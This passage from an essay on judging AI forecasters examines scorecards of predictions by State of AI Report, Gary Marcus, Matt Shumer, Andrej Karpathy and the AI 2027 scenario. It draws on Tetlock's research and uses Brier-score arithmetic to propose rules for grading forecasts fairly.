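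Without stated probabilities, nobody can check the authors' calibration either. If they had been 60% confident of every prediction, their Brier score, leaving out the partial hits, would be 0.24, slightly better than that of someone who always says 50%. If they had been 90% confident, the same hits and misses would give a score of 0.34, which is much worse.

The authors publish a reason for every verdict, so readers can check them. Three of the hits in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), which lists all the verdicts, look generous:

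- In 2021 they predicted that a small hybrid model would match the best accuracy on the image benchmark ImageNet, 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The model they cite scored 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters, so it missed both conditions.
- In 2023 they predicted that an AI-generated song would reach the top 10 of the Billboard Hot 100 or Spotify's Top Hits 2024. They cite one song that had "already" done this and another that reached number 27 in Germany, which is neither chart.
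- Also in 2023, they predicted that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running AI models. According to a note on the scorecard, the next edition broadened this to "acquires or builds". The authors say elsewhere that they never edit the original wording.

The grading's own definition of a partial hit includes predictions that came close to a threshold without crossing it. If all three generously graded hits became partial hits, the hit rate would fall from 48% to 43%, and the rate with half credit for partial hits from 57% to 55%. So the generous verdicts matter less than the missing probabilities.

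In 2025, State of AI Report predicted that opposition to data centres would spread across the United States and sway some elections in 2026. It graded the prediction a partial hit before the November elections, too early to know whether the part about elections was true. Its page *The Calls We Got Right* (2026) lists the prediction first among the successes, although it also gives the actual grade.

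The authors are stricter about timing. In 2018 they predicted that access to Asian chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They graded the prediction a miss a year later and have kept that grade, although chips were at the centre of the conflict by 2022. They also report that their predictions about industry did better than those about investment (75% against 38%, with half credit for partial hits). But only four predictions were about investment, so changing one miss to a hit would have raised that score from 38% to 63%.

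Some of the nine predictions for 2027 are easy to check, such as the prediction that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable for purchases by AI agents. Another reads, in full, "AGI 2027". AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, but companies and researchers disagree about when a system qualifies. To grade this prediction, the authors will have to choose a definition after seeing what the systems of 2027 can do.

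### Gary Marcus and the scenario's postponement

In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus judged the scenario by its final date. He declared in November 2025 that it had failed, because Kokotajlo had moved his own expectations beyond 2027. Three months later, the AI Futures Project graded the events the scenario had predicted for 2025, and found that progress was at 65% of the predicted pace and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Neither assessment could settle whether AGI would arrive in 2027.

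Marcus also quoted his earlier statement that the future would very probably not go as the scenario described. That prediction is hard to get wrong. If a scenario contains 20 independent details, each with a 90% chance of coming true, the chance that all of them do is 12%.

Marcus's claim that AGI won't arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, is much more useful, because it has a date and other people now clearly disagree with it. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Suppose Marcus gives this a 5% chance and they give it 50%. The result would favour Marcus by a factor of 1.9 (0.95 ÷ 0.5) if such AI doesn't arrive by then, and favour them by a factor of 10 if it does. Marcus would need about four such results in his favour to offset one against him.

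Marcus publishes annual lists of predictions too. For 2025 he predicted that there would be no AGI and that companies would hype AI agents that remained unreliable. Both predictions look right, but *AI 2027* also placed AGI later than 2025 and described that year's agents as impressive in theory and unreliable in practice. Since the sceptic and the enthusiasts agreed, the outcome can't show which of them understands AI better. Marcus ruled out AGI again for 2026, and a forecaster who does this every year will be right until the year AGI arrives.

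Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, is a better test. At the end of 2024 they agreed on ten tasks, ranging from following the plot of a new film to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. A panel of judges will decide whether AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

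At these stakes, the bet made financial sense for Brundage only if he thought his chance of winning was above 91% (20,000 ÷ 22,000), and for Marcus only if he thought his own was above 9%. Marcus could therefore think he would probably lose and still find the terms attractive. People also bet for publicity or to make a point, so these percentages are not reliable estimates of what either man believed.

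With the threshold set at eight tasks, seven successes would produce the same winner as none, so readers will learn more if the judges publish a verdict on each task. Marcus has also made claims that could be checked against data much sooner. For example, he argued that Claude Mythos Preview was close to the existing trend, a claim that held up better for software than for hacking.

### Matt Shumer's six months

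Matt Shumer, who runs the start-up OthersideAI, published an essay in February 2026 that spread widely online. Its most easily checked prediction, quoted in Fast Company's *AI is still both more and less amazing than we think*, was that if AI "even kind of works" on a task today, "you can be almost certain that in six months it'll do it near perfectly".

The prediction's six-month period ended in August. As a claim about every task, the prediction was wrong. OpenAI itself estimated that even in October its agents completed fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, although their success rate had doubled since March.

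These are demanding tasks, and Shumer may have been right about many easier ones. A fair test would have been to list, in February, 100 varied tasks that the best model completed about half the time, and then count, in August, how many the best new model completed at least 95% of the time. "Almost certain" suggests that about 95 of the 100 would reach that level.

Harry McCracken, who wrote the Fast Company article, called Shumer's prediction "extraordinarily unlikely", which is as confident as Shumer's wording but in the opposite direction. If Shumer's words meant a 95% chance for each task and McCracken's meant 5%, and 40 of the 100 tasks had passed the test, Shumer's Brier score would be 0.54 and McCracken's 0.36. Both are worse than the 0.25 that someone would have scored by saying 50% every time.

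McCracken suggests not believing that AI will do something well until it does. This amounts to predicting no change, which is often hard to beat over a few months. Over a year it can fail badly, as it would have when the best score on the MATH benchmark rose from 6.9% to 50.3%.

Shumer also wrote that ChatGPT's habit of confidently stating nonsense was "ancient history". On the day McCracken read this, he asked Claude Opus 4.6 about newspaper comics, and it repeatedly matched cartoonists with the wrong strips. His conversation is enough to refute the claim that models no longer make things up, but it doesn't show how often they do, and McCracken agrees that they do it much less than before. Shumer may have meant only that people shouldn't judge current models by those of two years earlier, which is good advice.

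McCracken adds that Shumer had previously made claims about a model's benchmark scores that turned out to be untrue. That is a strong reason to check any test result he reports, but a weaker reason to reject his forecasts, since anyone can compare those with what happens.

### Andrej Karpathy's change of view

In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the output of AI agents slop and said AGI was about a decade away. By December, after trying newer coding agents, he was describing an upheaval in his profession. Twyman retells this in *Daily AI Report from D.C*, drawing on a podcast by Rob Wiblin, who had himself concluded that AI progress was slumping and then publicly admitted his mistake.

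Karpathy's two statements about agents may both have been correct, because he was describing different tools. Tens of thousands of other programmers reported a similar change that December, after using Claude Opus 4.5. If the tools had improved that much, an expert who described them the same way in both months would have been wrong once.

Karpathy's AGI forecast is a separate claim. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades the predictions of the AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, still lists Karpathy as expecting AGI in about a decade. Someone can believe both that agents have transformed programming and that AGI is ten years away, so his enthusiasm in December isn't evidence that he had changed his forecast.

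When someone changes a forecast, a fair grader keeps the old one and scores each for as long as it stood. Suppose three people forecast over a year whether an event will happen by December, and it does. The first says 20% throughout and gets a Brier score of 0.64, where lower is better. The second says 20% until the end of June and 80% afterwards, and averages 0.34. The third says 60% all year and scores 0.16. Updating improved the second person's score, but her first six months still count against her. If graders counted only final forecasts, people could wait until December and base their answers on news of the outcome.

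Changing one's mind too much is also a fault, and there is a way to measure it. If a forecaster's probabilities are sound and she starts at p, the squares of all her later changes, added up until the question is settled, should average

p(1 − p).

A forecaster who starts at 40% should therefore use up 0.24 on average. If she drops to 15% and then jumps to 60%, she has already used 0.25² + 0.45² = 0.265, and the question is still open. This can happen to anyone once, but if it happens on most of her questions, she is overreacting to news. *AI 2027* moved its dates later during 2025 and sharply earlier in November 2026, so it would be a good candidate for this test once enough of its forecasts have been settled.

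### Tetlock's political experts

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* reports the best-known study of how accurate public experts are. Between the mid-1980s and 2003, he collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most questions offered three possible futures, such as a rise, a fall or little change, and the experts gave each one a probability. They made about 28,000 forecasts, containing 82,361 probabilities.

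Tetlock compared the experts' predictions with simple rules. One rule was to give every outcome the same probability, and the experts as a group barely beat it. Other rules were to predict that each outcome would be as common as in the past, or that the latest trend would continue, and the experts did no better than the best of these. Experts forecasting in their own speciality were hardly more accurate than experts from other fields who followed the news.

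The experts who appeared most in the media were less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues, largely because they were more overconfident. Tetlock links this to their way of thinking. Experts who explained everything through one big idea made worse forecasts than those who combined many small considerations, but they also told simpler and bolder stories, which journalists like. The media may therefore choose experts who are already less accurate, so fame itself need not reduce accuracy.

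This may not apply as well to AI, because benchmark scores and spending on computing have followed steadier trends than wars and elections, and so may be easier to forecast. That may not help the experts much, though, because simple rules also do well when trends are steady. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which included questions about AI, individual forecasters again failed to beat a formula that extended the trend.

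People who run AI companies also have private information and can influence the outcome. Tetlock's experts could rarely bring about the events they predicted, but Amodei can tell his engineers to use Claude for more of their code. If AI research is starting to speed itself up, forecasts that extend past trends will be too low when they matter most. Extrapolating from Anthropic's progress before October 2025 would have missed the acceleration that METR measured.

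The finding about fame is especially hard to apply here. Tetlock promised his experts anonymity and asked them fixed questions, so he measured what they believed in private, not what they said on television. Nobody has asked Marcus, Shumer, Karpathy and a group of unknown researchers the same questions. Until someone does, fame is a reason to expect some overconfidence, but a person's own graded forecasts should count for much more.

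### Rules for a fair record

A fair record starts with every prediction a person made in a given place and period, such as on a blog in 2025. A grader who starts from the predictions people remember will mostly find striking successes and embarrassing failures. Predictions too vague to grade also belong in the record, under their own heading, because someone who made 50 predictions, only five of which can be checked, has mostly avoided being graded.

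The grader should write down what counts as success, the data source and the grading date before the outcome is known. The two-year scorecard of Aschenbrenner's predictions similarly states which developments would change its grades. The date matters because early and late grades can differ. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) judged the scenario in July 2025, only 13% of the way to the scenario's date for fully self-improving AI. In October, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that an AI score for computer use had exceeded the level predicted for August, about two months late.

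Both graders were outsiders, which helps, but outsiders can have sympathies too. The October grader said *AI 2027* was the first thing to make the urgency of AI's dangers feel real. It is safer to have two people with opposing views grade the same list separately, and then publish the verdicts they disagree on.

A simple baseline shows how hard the predictions were. For a predicted number, the baseline can be the trend at the time of publication, extended forward. For a predicted event, it can be the average probability that other people gave at the time. The State of AI Report already invites readers to vote on its nine open predictions. If it asked them for probabilities and published the averages now, anyone could work out in 2027 how many of the nine an ordinary reader would have expected to come true.

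Predictions that depend on the same cause should count roughly once. If n predictions are equally important and each pair has a correlation of ρ, they contain about as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Seven of the 15 numbers in the first grading of *AI 2027* concerned compute. If the errors in those seven had a correlation of 0.5, they were worth 7 ÷ 4, or 1.75 independent predictions. Even if the other eight were unrelated to them and to each other, the whole list would be worth fewer than ten.
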